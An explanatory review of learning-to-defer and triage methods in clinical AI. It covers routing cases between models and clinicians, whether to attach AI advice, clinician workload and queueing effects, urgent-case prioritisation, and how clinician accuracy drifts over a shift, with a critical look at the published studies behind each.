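In *L2D-Clinical*, Kondadadi and Ortega (2026) tested deferral from one AI model to another on medical text. A small language model trained for the task reads each text first, and the system passes some texts to GPT-5-nano, a general-purpose large language model from OpenAI. One task was to identify which sentences in published case reports describe a harmful drug reaction. The other was to judge from hospital discharge summaries whether a treatment had worked, done harm or done neither. The scores in the table are F1 scores.

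| Task | Small model alone | Large model alone | With deferral | Share deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug reactions (500 sentences) | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.928 | 7% |
| Treatment outcomes (279 examples) | 0.887 | 0.967 | 0.980 | 16.8% |

The deferral rule is a simple statistical model (logistic regression) that estimates the chance that the small model is wrong. It uses 18 features, including how evenly the small model spreads its probability over the possible answers, text length and the presence of words such as "caused by". The rule tends to keep explicitly worded sentences with the small model and send hedged ones, such as those describing dizziness "possibly related to" a new drug, to the large model.

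In the drug-reaction task, deferring to the large model helped even though that model was much worse overall. It caught 95% of the reactions, compared with 88% for the small model, but raised many more false alarms. Deferring random sentences at the same rate lowered the F1 score to 0.903, so it mattered which sentences were deferred.

The gain is small in absolute terms. Based on the reported accuracies, the small model made 26 errors in 500 sentences and the combined system made 21. With a plain cut-off at 95% confidence instead of the learned rule, the combined system made 23.

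The two models often misread the same sentences. The large model was wrong on 17% of all the sentences, but the accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on 16 of the 26 (62%) that the small model misread. Any rule for choosing between the two models would therefore have made at least 16 errors.

On treatment outcomes, the figures correspond to 15 errors for the small model, 9 for the large one and 4 for the combination. Kondadadi and Ortega emphasise the combination's gain of 9.3 F1 points over the small model, but its gain over the better single model is 1.3 points. The test was probably also easier than real work. The correct answers came from two other large language models, and the researchers dropped the 16% of examples on which those models disagreed. A human expert checked 139 of the remaining labels and agreed with all of them.

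A specialist model is the right recipient when it answers the question that made the first model uncertain and tends to make different mistakes from the first model. Speed is seldom an obstacle, and Kondadadi and Ortega assume that a call to the large model takes 850 milliseconds. The larger practical issue with a cloud service is that patient data leaves the hospital.

An extra model can still delay a clinician's review. Suppose the 3 a.m. film goes to a model that detects only collapsed lungs. If it finds one, the system can alert the doctor at once. If it finds none, the doctor still has to read the film, because the patient is breathless and may have pneumonia. The delay is negligible if the model takes a second, but it matters if the model needs another scan or runs only once an hour. When a clinician will almost certainly have to see the case, the system should notify the clinician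 first and run the second model in the meantime. Each additional model that is allowed to close cases can also close one wrongly.

### Sending AI advice with the case

Passing a case to a clinician leaves another choice open, which is whether to include the AI's opinion. Montreuil and colleagues treat each combination of expert and advice as a separate option with its own expected cost. The best option is the pair with the lowest

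$$E[\text{loss from errors} \mid x] + \text{price of the expert} + \text{price of the advice}.$$

The table applies this to the 3 a.m. film, using invented numbers. A miss again counts as a loss of 100 units, and reading the advice takes the clinician a little extra time.

| Option | Chance of a miss | Price | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 9% | 0 | 9 |
| Doctor on duty, no advice | 12% | 2 | 14 |
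| Doctor on duty, with advice | 5% | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Radiologist on call, no advice | 4% | 6 | 10 |
| Radiologist on call, with advice | 4% | 6.5 | 10.5 |

The doctor on duty is the worst choice without AI advice but the best with it, because the advice corrects many of her mistakes and doesn't help the radiologist. A system that picks the best unaided reader before considering advice would never choose the doctor on duty with advice.

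Choosing a clinician and choosing whether to give them advice can also interfere with each other in training. Suppose clinician A has an expected loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and clinician B has an expected loss of 0.20 either way. The right choice is A without advice. Montreuil and colleagues prove that a system can choose B instead if it is trained with a seemingly natural loss that multiplies a term for the clinician by a term for the advice. In one version of this loss, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.40, where lower is better, because the option of giving A advice counts against A even though the system would never use it.

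Sun and colleagues tested a three-way rule of this kind on Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read with and without AI. The system could report the AI's answer, send the case to a radiologist without advice, or send it with the AI's advice. They describe the study as the first to evaluate learning to defer on real medical images with real readers.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
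|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 0.919 |
| AI alone | 0.920 |
| Radiologists with AI advice on every case | 0.923 |
| Ordinary learning to defer | 0.920 |
| Three-way rule | 0.975 |

Ordinary deferral did no better than the AI alone. The three-way rule cut the error rate from about 8% to 2.5% while deferring 38.2% of cases.

A "case" in this study is one finding on one film, and the system routed each of 14 findings separately, so a deferral rate of 38% doesn't mean that 62% of films need no radiologist. The best version of the rule used the name of the finding and the AI's output, but a version that used only the name also reached 0.975. A name-only rule sends a given finding, such as an enlarged heart, to the same recipient on every film, so a hospital could write it down as a list of 14 entries. Because some findings would always go to a radiologist, a radiologist would have to open every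 film.

This also makes it harder to explain why ordinary deferral failed. Sun and colleagues suspect that the rule overfit, learning accidental patterns in a small dataset, but a rule with only 14 choices to make has little room to overfit. The large effect of adding one more option needs confirmation on other data.

The study has other limits. No single radiologist had read enough films to train a rule, so the researchers pooled readings from different radiologists into one composite, which may be more accurate than the individual on duty. They also tested the three-way rule on two larger datasets, where it reached 0.988 and 0.969, compared with 0.950 and 0.953 respectively for ordinary deferral. These datasets contain real radiologists' readings, but none made with AI advice. The researchers simulated both the AI's answers and the advised readings by flipping correct answers at random,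 with a different error rate for each finding. A rule that learns which option is best for each finding is bound to do well on data made this way.

### Deferring some cases or advising on all of them

Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, argue against deferral altogether. They say that clinicians may come to trust the machine too much on the cases it decides, and that they get no help on the cases it passes to them, which are the hard ones. In their alternative, learning to guide, the AI writes a short description of what is visible in each X-ray, without suggesting a diagnosis, and a clinician makes every decision.

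Their evidence is preliminary. They trained a model to predict how informative an AI-written description is, so they could use its predictions to improve the descriptions. The "human judgements" in the experiment were scores computed from the labels of existing radiology reports, and no doctor used the descriptions to make a diagnosis.

Strong, Men and Noble (2024) reply in *Towards Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* that advising clinicians on every case leaves them with the time pressure and fatigue that deferral is supposed to relieve. In their guided deferral system, the AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to clinicians with advice.

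A language model reads written reports of lower-back MRI scans and decides whether each report describes any of three types of narrowing at each of six levels of the spine. For an uncertain case, it gives the main reason for the diagnosis, the main reason against it and the chance that the diagnosis applies, as a percentage. In one example, a report describes a narrowed opening that presses on a nerve but never names the condition at that level, and the model estimates the chance at 60%.

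The model's stated confidence percentages are badly calibrated, differing from its accuracy by 27 points on average. A small classifier that uses the model's internal state instead had a gap of 1 point, and the researchers used it to decide which cases to defer. The classifier needs access to the model's internals, which commercial services usually don't give. The 1-point gap may also make the classifier look better calibrated than it is, because about 95% of the answers in the data are "no". In the published version, in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, Strong, Men and Noble (2025) warn that standard calibration measures have drawbacks on such unbalanced data and propose an alternative.

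In a pilot study, 20 participants judged the 30 most uncertain cases, about 5% of the test set. They answered each case first and saw the AI's guidance only if they disagreed with its prediction. All 20 became more accurate with the guidance, and whether they changed their answer depended on whether the AI was right. However, learning that the AI disagrees is itself a hint, so the written reasons may not explain all of the improvement. Participants also received no guidance when they and the AI made the same mistake. A clinician who sees the advice before forming an opinion may react differently.

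Banerjee and colleagues are right that ordinary deferral leaves clinicians alone with the hard cases, but guided deferral largely answers that objection. Their worry that clinicians will trust the AI too much applies when a clinician signs off on the AI's decision. If the AI closes the case alone, the danger is that nobody catches its error. The remaining disagreement is about workload and depends on how many cases a service can safely close without a clinician. In Sun and colleagues' baselines, advice on every case raised the radiologists' accuracy only from 91.9% to 92.3%, which is weak evidence against advising on every case.

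### Clinicians the system has never seen

A deferral rule trained on one group of clinicians can go wrong when a new clinician comes on duty. Tailor and colleagues give the example of a radiologist from a neighbouring hospital who fills in during a staff shortage. The usual methods would require a new rule and training data from that radiologist.

The simplest alternative is to treat every newcomer as an average clinician. Suppose the model is right on 85% of films of small children, while half the radiologists are right on 95% of them and the other half on 65%, for an average of 80%. A rule based on that average would leave all these films to the model, and the system would be right 85% of the time. A rule that could tell the radiologists apart would defer only to the stronger half, and the system would be right 90% of the time if both halves worked the same number of shifts.

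Tailor and colleagues make the rule depend on a description of the clinician as well as on the case. The description could be facts such as years of practice and qualifications, but their main method uses a small set of the clinician's past decisions on cases with known answers. One version fine-tunes a model of a typical expert on these decisions. Another summarises them with a neural network that gives more weight to past cases resembling the new one, so for a child's X-ray, the clinician's record with children counts most.

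The methods did well on image recognition, traffic signs and skin lesions, even as the experts became more varied. They are based on the assumption that a new clinician comes from the same population as those in the training data. This is reasonable for a visiting radiologist with similar training, but much less so for an emergency doctor covering a radiologist's shift.

A clinician's accuracy is hard to estimate from a small set of past decisions. If a newcomer reads 16 of 20 children's films correctly, her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The learned methods help by using information from other clinicians, which works only to the extent that clinicians resemble one another.

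Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of readings needed. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses a few real decisions from each expert to generate artificial ones for training. The rule performed nearly as well as one trained on complete data and also worked for new experts. The method depends on the quality of the real decisions, because errors in them could carry over into the artificial ones.

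*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) routes cases without training a deferral rule. It uses conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible diagnoses large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. If the set contains several diagnoses, the case goes to the expert best at telling them apart. Where data were scarce, this method matched or beat learned rules with up to 91.3% fewer expert readings. A new radiologist would still have to complete a short assessment before the system could choose her for a particular kind of case.

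### When the clinician is the weaker party

Recent comparisons challenge the assumption in most designs that the clinician is the safe recipient for some diagnostic work. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced results, published in *Science*, for its diagnostic system MAI-DxO. The system has several AI agents with different roles discuss a case, ask questions and order tests. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

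The physicians could consult reference material, but KultureGeek's *MAI-DxO* reports that without it they scored 22% on the hard cases. Most of the AI's advantage came from the underlying language model rather than the discussion between agents. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports that GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, was right on 78.9% of the hard cases.

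These averages suggest that a system should rarely pass such cases to a generalist working alone. If the AI's and the physician's errors were unrelated, the physician would be right and the AI wrong on about 6% of the hard cases (36.1% of the 16.8% that the AI got wrong). The actual share may be smaller, because cases the AI gets wrong are probably harder than average for the physician too. Deferral would help only if the rule could identify the cases that the physician would get right and the AI wrong.

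The comparison provides little evidence about better recipients because it didn't include the specialists or whole teams who normally handle cases like these. A system that is unsure about a rare disease should probably look for the right specialist instead of defaulting to whoever is on duty.

The cases were also simulated. Physicians and AI got their information as text, so nobody could see the patient, which removes some of what clinicians contribute. When the original record didn't contain the result of a requested test, the simulation could make up a plausible one. The hard cases included no healthy or mildly ill people. Today Headline's *Microsoft AI diagnoses complex medical cases with 85% accuracy, study finds* reports that when Microsoft tested an earlier version on the same 304 cases in 2025, its researchers said it was unclear how often the system would give false alarms. A night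 service sees many patients with nothing seriously wrong, and false alarms there use up beds and scans.

The emergency cases are closer to ordinary work but still selective. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* explains that they came from patients the hospital later admitted, with a clear complaint and a final diagnosis. This leaves out patients who were sent home or went straight to intensive care. Clinicians reviewed 71 cases from the wider collection and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 of them. If the unreviewed cases have a similar error rate, the accuracy figures for both sides are less exact than they look.

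In another study in *Science*, from April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI reasoning model on records of real emergency patients. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). In one case, it correctly suspected from the records that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained the symptoms. The study makes it harder to dismiss the Microsoft result as a product of unusual teaching cases, although reading a record is only part of seeing a patient.

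Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess plan to test MAI-DxO during real care. Inc. Russia reports that patients will go through the usual steps, from triage to the discharge decision, and that those who consent will also get the system's recommendations for comparison with the doctors' decisions. If the study records both answers for each patient, it could show for which patients the doctors were right and the system was wrong. Designing a deferral rule requires this information, which the published averages don't provide.

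## Limited clinician time and waiting cases

Knowing which clinician reads a case best is of limited use if that clinician already has a long queue. Suppose a radiologist reads 10 cases an hour on average and the system defers 6 an hour to her. Each case then takes an average of 15 minutes to come back, including 6 minutes of reading. If the system defers 9 an hour, the average is 60 minutes. The formula, in hours, is

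$$\text{mean time} = \frac{1}{\text{cases read per hour} - \text{cases arriving per hour}}.$$

This queueing model assumes that cases arrive at random moments but at a steady average rate, and that one radiologist reads them in order of arrival and does nothing else. Reading times follow an exponential distribution, with many short readings and a few long ones. At 10 arrivals an hour, the queue keeps growing. For a night doctor who also treats patients, this happens at a much lower arrival rate.

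A modest change to the deferral rule can therefore have a large effect on waiting. If 20 films arrive each hour, raising the deferral rate from 30% to 45% increases deferrals from 6 to 9 an hour, and each one then takes four times as long.

Most of the extra waiting from deferring one more case falls on other patients. At 6 deferrals an hour, the case adds about 38 minutes of patient time, 15 of them for its own patient. At 9 an hour, it adds about 10 hours, one of them for its own patient. The earlier cost example counts each reading as a constant 2 units, which can be reasonable on a quiet night but is too low when the queue is long.

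### Fixed workload limits

A simple way to protect clinicians' time is to give each of them a quota. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) divide cases into batches, such as a day's work, and set how many each expert can take from each batch. Their system estimates how likely the AI and each expert are to be right on every case. It then searches the assignments that stay within the quotas for the one with the highest expected number of correct decisions.

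It helps to consider the whole batch because a clinician who takes one case may not have time for another. Suppose the night doctor has time for one of two films. On the film that arrives first, the model is right 80% of the time and the doctor 90%. On the other, the model is right 60% of the time and the doctor 95%. A system that takes films one at a time gives her the first film, for an expected 1.5 correct readings (0.90 + 0.60). Giving her the second film instead raises the expected number to 1.75 (0.80 + 0.95).

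The method can learn from data in which only one expert has judged each case, because a single model covers the whole team and takes the expert's identity as an input. This suits hospitals, where most films get only one reading.

Alves and colleagues tested joint assignment on fraud detection, with an AI model and nine simulated analysts reviewing suspicious applications for bank accounts. The cost of errors was about 6% to 15% lower than with a method that gives each case to the best expert who still has room, though in one of the six scenarios the difference could have been due to chance. That method also trained a separate model for each analyst, so joint assignment may not account for the whole gain. The test gave the AI only about a tenth of the cases, the same as each analyst, whereas a hospital would have little reason to limit the AI's caseload.

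Quotas work best when all the cases are available at once, as with a stack of screening mammograms. When cases arrive over time, a limit of 80 a day doesn't prevent 20 of them from arriving between 3 and 4 a.m.

Alves and colleagues also warn that if no clinician is available, a classifier that specialised through one-stage training has to decide the cases on which it is weakest. They therefore train the classifier separately, on all cases. A hospital that plans to fall back on the AI should at least measure its accuracy on the cases it normally defers, since its accuracy on the cases it keeps will overstate how well it performs on the deferred ones.

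### A price for each agent's capacity

Long-run workload limits lead to a surprisingly simple rule. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, proved that the best assignment gives each agent, human or AI, a fixed price and sends each case to the agent with the highest expected accuracy after subtracting that price:

$$\phi^*(x) = \arg\max_a \{\,p_a(x) - \lambda_a\,\}.$$

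Here $p_a(x)$ is the chance that agent $a$ is right on case $x$, and $\lambda_a$ is the penalty for using that agent's capacity. Suppose the radiologist's penalty is 0.10 and the AI's is zero. If she has a 95% chance of being right on a film and the AI has a 90% chance, the film goes to the AI, because 0.95 − 0.10 is less than 0.90. If her chance is 88% and the AI's is 70%, the film goes to her. She therefore reads the films on which her advantage is largest, up to her share of the work.

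The earlier rule had the same form, since it deferred a case when a reading lowered the chance of a miss by at least $c/C$. Here, nobody has to choose the threshold, because it is whatever value brings the workload to the intended share.

That value is unknown at the start, so Wu and colleagues estimate it with a running counter for each agent:

$$Q_{t+1} = \max(0,\; Q_t + I_t - \alpha).$$

$I_t$ is 1 if the agent received case $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the agent's intended share of cases. The counter rises when the agent receives a case and falls when another agent does. The estimated price is the counter times a constant, which was 0.5 in most of the experiments.

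The table follows four films, assuming that only the radiologist's time is limited and that she should read one film in five.

| Film | Radiologist's price | AI's chance of being right | Radiologist's chance, less her price | Reader | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.90 | Radiologist | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 | AI | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 | Radiologist | 1.4 |
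| 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 | AI | 1.2 |

The early choices are rough. The radiologist gets film 1, where her advantage over the AI is only 5 points, and film 2 then stays with the AI even though her advantage is 25 points. A smaller constant makes the threshold for sending her a film steadier, but her workload can then move further from the intended share.

The method made fewer errors than random assignment at every workload split Wu and colleagues tested. One test used two AI classifiers of medical images, trained on data from different hospitals and tested on data from a third. The method's error rate was about 23% when the classifiers shared the work equally. An optimistic benchmark, which used advance information about the classifiers' strengths and had no workload limits, had an error rate of 16%. Other tests used language models and, in one case, a person labelling everyday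 images, but none used clinicians.

For a hospital at night, the method's main limitation is that it defines capacity as a long-run share of cases, fixed in advance. The counter falls with each arriving case, however much time has passed. If ten films arrive within five minutes and the AI takes the last nine, the penalty for sending the radiologist a case drops as though she had had time to catch up. The method also assumes that the right answer is known as soon as someone decides, and it does not handle changes in the pool of experts, which Dang and colleagues' online method addresses.

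### Deferral with a live queue

In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) add a queue to learning to defer. They study platforms that use AI to judge posts and send some to human reviewers. They argue that fixed thresholds can be inefficient there, partly because review capacity and the flow of posts change over time.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, a paper from October 2026, work out how the threshold should move with the queue. In their model, time passes in rounds. A question arrives, a language model answers it with some level of confidence, and the system either accepts the answer or puts the question in a queue for human experts. The cost of each round is

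$$c_{\text{hold}}\,B + c_{\text{exp}}\,A + c_e\,(1 - A)(1 - Y).$$

$B$ is the number of cases already waiting, $A$ is 1 if the system defers, and $Y$ is 1 if the model's answer is right. The penalty is $c_{\text{hold}}$ per round for each waiting case, $c_{\text{exp}}$ for each deferral, and $c_e$ for each wrong answer that the system accepts.

If the model is right with probability $h$ at this level of confidence, accepting its answer has an expected cost of $c_e(1 - h)$. Deferring costs $c_{\text{exp}}$ plus all the additional waiting that one more case will cause. Saketos and colleagues call this total the marginal cost of deferral, $M(B)$, and calculate it by working backwards from the last round. The best rule is to defer when

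$$h < 1 - M(B)/c_e.$$

$M(B)$ provably never falls as the backlog grows, so a longer queue either lowers the threshold or leaves it unchanged. When the threshold falls, the system accepts answers it would otherwise have deferred.

In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a deferral and 0.03 for each round of waiting. The experts finish a case in 35% of rounds, and the queue holds at most eight cases. The table shows the thresholds that follow from these settings if a new case doesn't delay any others. The actual thresholds are the same or lower, because a new case can delay later ones.

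| Cases already waiting | Marginal cost of deferral | The system defers if the model's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 7 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 8 (full) | Deferral impossible | Accepts every answer |

With seven cases waiting, the system would accept an answer that had only a 10% chance of being right. In the experiment's settings, a wrong answer is only as bad as one case waiting 33 rounds. A hospital would choose different numbers, but the threshold for accepting an answer would still fall as more cases waited.

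The model's accuracy at each level of confidence is unknown at first and can be estimated only from deferred cases that an expert has answered. Saketos and colleagues use a cautious estimate, roughly the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the results so far. In a planned run of 100,000 cases, if the model has been right on 80% of the expert-answered cases, its estimated accuracy is 24% after 20 such cases, 63% after 200 and 75% after 2,000. The system therefore defers many cases at first and accepts more of the model's answers as evidence accumulates.

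Using the plain average of 80% from the start would be risky. If the first few answers happen to be right, the system starts to accept answers at that level of confidence and stops receiving corrections, so the mistake may never be detected.

Saketos and colleagues tested the method on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, using two small Qwen language models. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as its confidence. This was a poor guide to accuracy, which hardly varied with confidence except when all 20 answers agreed. Even then, the larger model was right only 79% of the time. The table gives the larger model's results as the extra loss over 100,000 questions, compared with a rule that uses the true accuracies. Each wrong answer counts as one unit of loss.

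| Deferral rule | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Cautious estimates, less cautious variant | 40 |
| Cautious estimates | 100 |
| Plain averages | 2,237 |
| Taking the model's confidence at face value | 2,579 |
| Learning the accuracies but ignoring the queue | 7,610 |

In this comparison, ignoring the queue worsened results more than any other mistake. But taking the queue into account made almost no difference when the experts could finish every case before the next one arrived.

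This test used the answer key as the expert, and the model assumes that experts are always right. Deferral is less valuable when experts can be wrong, so a rule that ignores their errors will defer too often. Expert errors also distort the system's estimate of the AI's accuracy. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, the clinician is right on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 74% of the questions, so a system that treats the clinician's answers as the truth will estimate the AI's accuracy at 74%.

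The other assumption that affects safety is that the system must accept the AI's answer when the queue is full, however doubtful that answer is. The model also gives every waiting case the same cost per round, so a breathless patient counts as no more urgent than a routine check-up. It also assumes that difficult questions take experts no longer than easy ones, although Saketos and colleagues suggest relaxing this in later work.

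### The same patient on a busy night

In the original example, a case with an 8% chance of a miss by the AI went to the clinician because deferring it had an expected loss of 5 units, compared with 8 for leaving it with the AI. Suppose that on a busy night, waiting adds 4 units to the expected loss of every deferral. Deferring now has an expected loss of 9, so the case stays with the AI. Although the patient, the film and the model are the same, the chance of a miss rises from the clinician's 3% to the AI's 8% because other patients also need the clinician.

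If a clinician misses 3% of such cases, the AI normally handles a case itself when its own chance of a miss is below 5%. Adding a penalty for waiting raises that limit to 9%. A hospital that tested the system at the 5% limit has no evidence about how it performs on cases between the two limits.

In simulations by Saketos and colleagues, accuracy was lower when the penalty for waiting was higher or the expert was slower, even though the deferral rule was adapting to the queue as intended. When they raised the penalty a hundredfold, the deferral rate fell from 50% to 23% and the share of questions answered correctly fell from 91% to 81%. In another set of simulations, that share was 99% when an expert could answer every deferred question at once, and 77% when the expert finished a case in only one round in five.

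There is a reasonable argument for such a rule, because waiting harms patients too and emergency departments already give each patient less attention when they are full. If the penalty for waiting measures the harm to everyone else in the queue, sending the 8% case to the clinician would do more harm than good overall. The argument is much weaker if the penalty instead reflects staff costs or a target for turnaround times. It also depends on the AI's estimate of its own errors, and a miscalibrated model is most dangerous when the system relies on it most heavily.

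### Alternatives to accepting more AI risk

A hospital can limit the effect by setting a maximum risk for cases the AI handles alone. With a ceiling of 7%, the 8% case goes to a clinician on both nights. By the system's arithmetic, this is one unit worse on the busy night, a small sacrifice for a consistent standard. Below the ceiling, the threshold can still move with the backlog, so a 6% case might go to a clinician on a quiet night and stay with the AI on a busy one. Cardoso and colleagues similarly want hospital AI platforms to base the thresholds for their output checks on risk tolerance.

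A risk ceiling protects accuracy but makes cases wait longer. If 12 cases an hour exceed the ceiling and the radiologist reads 10, the queue grows by two an hour. After six hours, a new case has about 12 others ahead of it and waits more than an hour. So the hospital also needs a plan for cases that are too risky for the AI when no clinician is free to read them.

One option is to hold the 8% case until morning. This incurs the same 5 units as an ordinary deferral, plus any harm from the delay, so it is better than leaving the case with the AI if that harm is below 3 units. That may be true for a routine follow-up film but not for the breathless patient's. Held cases also add up. If 20 are waiting by morning, a radiologist who reads 10 an hour starts the day two hours behind.

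The hospital can also release the AI's answer as provisional and have a radiologist check it in the morning. The West Virginia hospital that Tranovich and colleagues studied handled its emergency doctors' readings this way. A morning check limits how long an error can last, but it comes too late for a patient who needs treatment overnight.

Calling in another reader or sending films to another site adds capacity or makes better use of existing capacity. The table compares these options in the queue example, assuming every reader handles 10 cases an hour.

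| Arrangement | Mean time for a deferred case |
|---|---|
| One radiologist, 9 deferrals an hour | 60 minutes |
| The AI keeps more cases, leaving 6 deferrals an hour | 15 minutes |
| A second radiologist shares the list | 7.5 minutes |
| Two equally busy sites pool their lists and radiologists | 32 minutes |

A second radiologist helps far more on a busy night than on a quiet one. On a quiet night with 6 deferrals an hour, adding one would reduce the average time only from 15 minutes to about 7. Someone who needs 45 minutes to reach the hospital should be called when the queue starts to grow, so the system has to alert a manager before capacity runs out. Legal requirements may also determine how many people must be on call.

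Pooling two sites nearly halves the time without extra staff, because a radiologist at one site can help when the other has a backlog. It helps less if both sites are overwhelmed at once, as may happen in a bad flu season. The remote radiologist cannot see the patient, and the deferral rule may lack data on how well she reads films from the patient's hospital.

If nobody can take a case that exceeds the ceiling, a safer default than letting the AI keep it is to leave it marked as unread and alert the doctor in charge, so that a person decides whether to act on the AI's answer. Letting the AI keep more cases is tempting as a default because it takes effect immediately and is the only option in the table that needs neither another person nor another site.

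### Moving urgent cases up the list

Worklist prioritisation doesn't create any reading time, so when some patients wait less, others wait more.

Reading flagged cases first shortens their wait substantially only when the queue is long. Suppose the software flags one case in ten and the radiologist reads flagged cases next, after finishing the current one. When 9 cases arrive per hour, the average wait before reading starts falls from 54 minutes to 6 for flagged cases and rises from 54 to 59 for the rest. When 6 arrive per hour, the wait falls from 9 minutes to 4 for flagged cases and rises by about half a minute for the rest.

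Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, found this pattern in a real hospital, an academic medical centre. The team, mostly FDA researchers, studied 11,252 chest scans for suspected pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). The hospital had introduced software from Aidoc that moves suspicious scans up the radiologists' list. The table shows the average time from the end of the scan to the first report for patients who had a clot.

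| | Before AI | With AI | Saving | Saving predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min | 29.6 min |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min (not significant) | 2.1 min |

The predictions come from QuCAD, a queueing model described in *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023). The model compares reading scans in order of arrival with reading them in the order the AI suggests. Its inputs include how often scans arrive, how long they take to read, how many radiologists are available and how accurate the AI is.

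Workload largely explains the difference between day and night. During working hours, a new examination of any type arrived every 2.2 minutes and took about 6 minutes to read, so three radiologists would have been busy about 95% of the time. Outside working hours, examinations arrived every 3.2 minutes, and three radiologists would have been busy about 64% of the time. According to the model, a fourth radiologist during the day would have reduced the AI's time saving to almost nothing, because there would have been hardly any queue. The saving could have been nearly an hour with one fewer radiologist at night and slightly slower arrivals.

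These results have some weaknesses. The researchers discarded 5,327 scans, about a third of the original set, because the report was recorded as earlier than the scan. They compared the periods before and after the software was introduced, and the later period ran to April 2022, so it included much of the COVID-19 pandemic. The number of radiologists is an estimate based on the department's statement that it usually had three or four on site.

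Differences in workload may explain why earlier studies had different results. Thompson and colleagues cite one study that found a significant saving of 12 minutes for pulmonary embolism and two that found nonsignificant savings of 7 and 8 minutes. Results varied even more for clots found by chance on scans done for other reasons. In one study, the median time to a report fell from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148 minutes, while another found no significant change. Non-urgent scans can wait for days, so the software can save more time on them.

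None of these figures covers patients whom the software doesn't flag. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extends QuCAD to include them. It simulates a radiologist reading brain scans for three kinds of stroke, with AI tools that flag two of them, a blocked large artery and bleeding under the brain's outer covering. In the simulation, patients with the third kind, subarachnoid haemorrhage, waited considerably longer than they would have without AI, although their condition is also an emergency.

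False alarms lengthen the wait for patients whose condition the AI tool does not target. In a simpler simulation with one tool, when the cut-off was set to give target patients the greatest benefit, patients with the untargeted kind of bleeding waited up to about 15 minutes longer. With a cut-off that flagged far more scans, that delay grew to about 50 minutes and the target patients benefited less. The simulations assume one radiologist who takes 30 minutes per scan, so the effects are larger than a well-staffed department would see. The researchers have not yet been able to check the delays against hospital records.

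Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News for *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage algorithms can slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which detections are real. Software that speeds up report writing may shorten the queue more. The magazine reports that a tool from the company Rad AI, which drafts a report's conclusions from the radiologist's dictation, saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift. If that held for the radiologist in the queue example, she could read 11.25 cases an hour instead of 10. At 9 deferrals an hour, the mean time would fall from 60 minutes to 27, even if the AI closed no more cases.

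## Clinicians whose accuracy changes over time

A radiologist who reads 10 cases an hour may be less accurate on the last film of her shift than on the first. A clinician's accuracy can change within hours, as she tires or takes a break, and over months, as she gains experience or loses practice. Most of the deferral rules described so far use past readings to estimate how often a clinician is right about each kind of case, but then treat that estimate as fixed.

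### Accuracy within a working day

One of the largest reported changes was in a study by Alshabibi and colleagues (2020) of 197 radiologists interpreting mammograms at workshops. Mou and colleagues report that specificity there was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. That difference would mean about 110 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women in the late morning.

In ordinary screening the change seems to be much smaller, and specificity changes in the opposite direction. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway's breast screening programme. They divided each radiologist's readings into batches separated by breaks of at least 15 minutes, and estimated accuracy at each position in the batch.

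| Position in the batch | Sensitivity | Specificity | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 94.8% | 35 seconds |
| 60th | 87.7% | 95.2% | 27 seconds |
| 150th | 85.9% | 95.9% | 23 seconds |

As a batch went on, readers became less likely to call a mammogram suspicious, whether or not the woman had cancer. Faster reading accounted for only about 17% of the drop in cancers found. Another cause may be that readers who have just seen many healthy women expect the next one to be healthy too. If so, the decline could be smaller in a deferred queue, where the AI has already handled the clearly normal mammograms and a higher share of the remaining women have cancer.

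The true sensitivity was probably lower at every position, because the analysis left out cancers found between screening rounds. It also left out readings made between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., so it provides no evidence about overnight accuracy.

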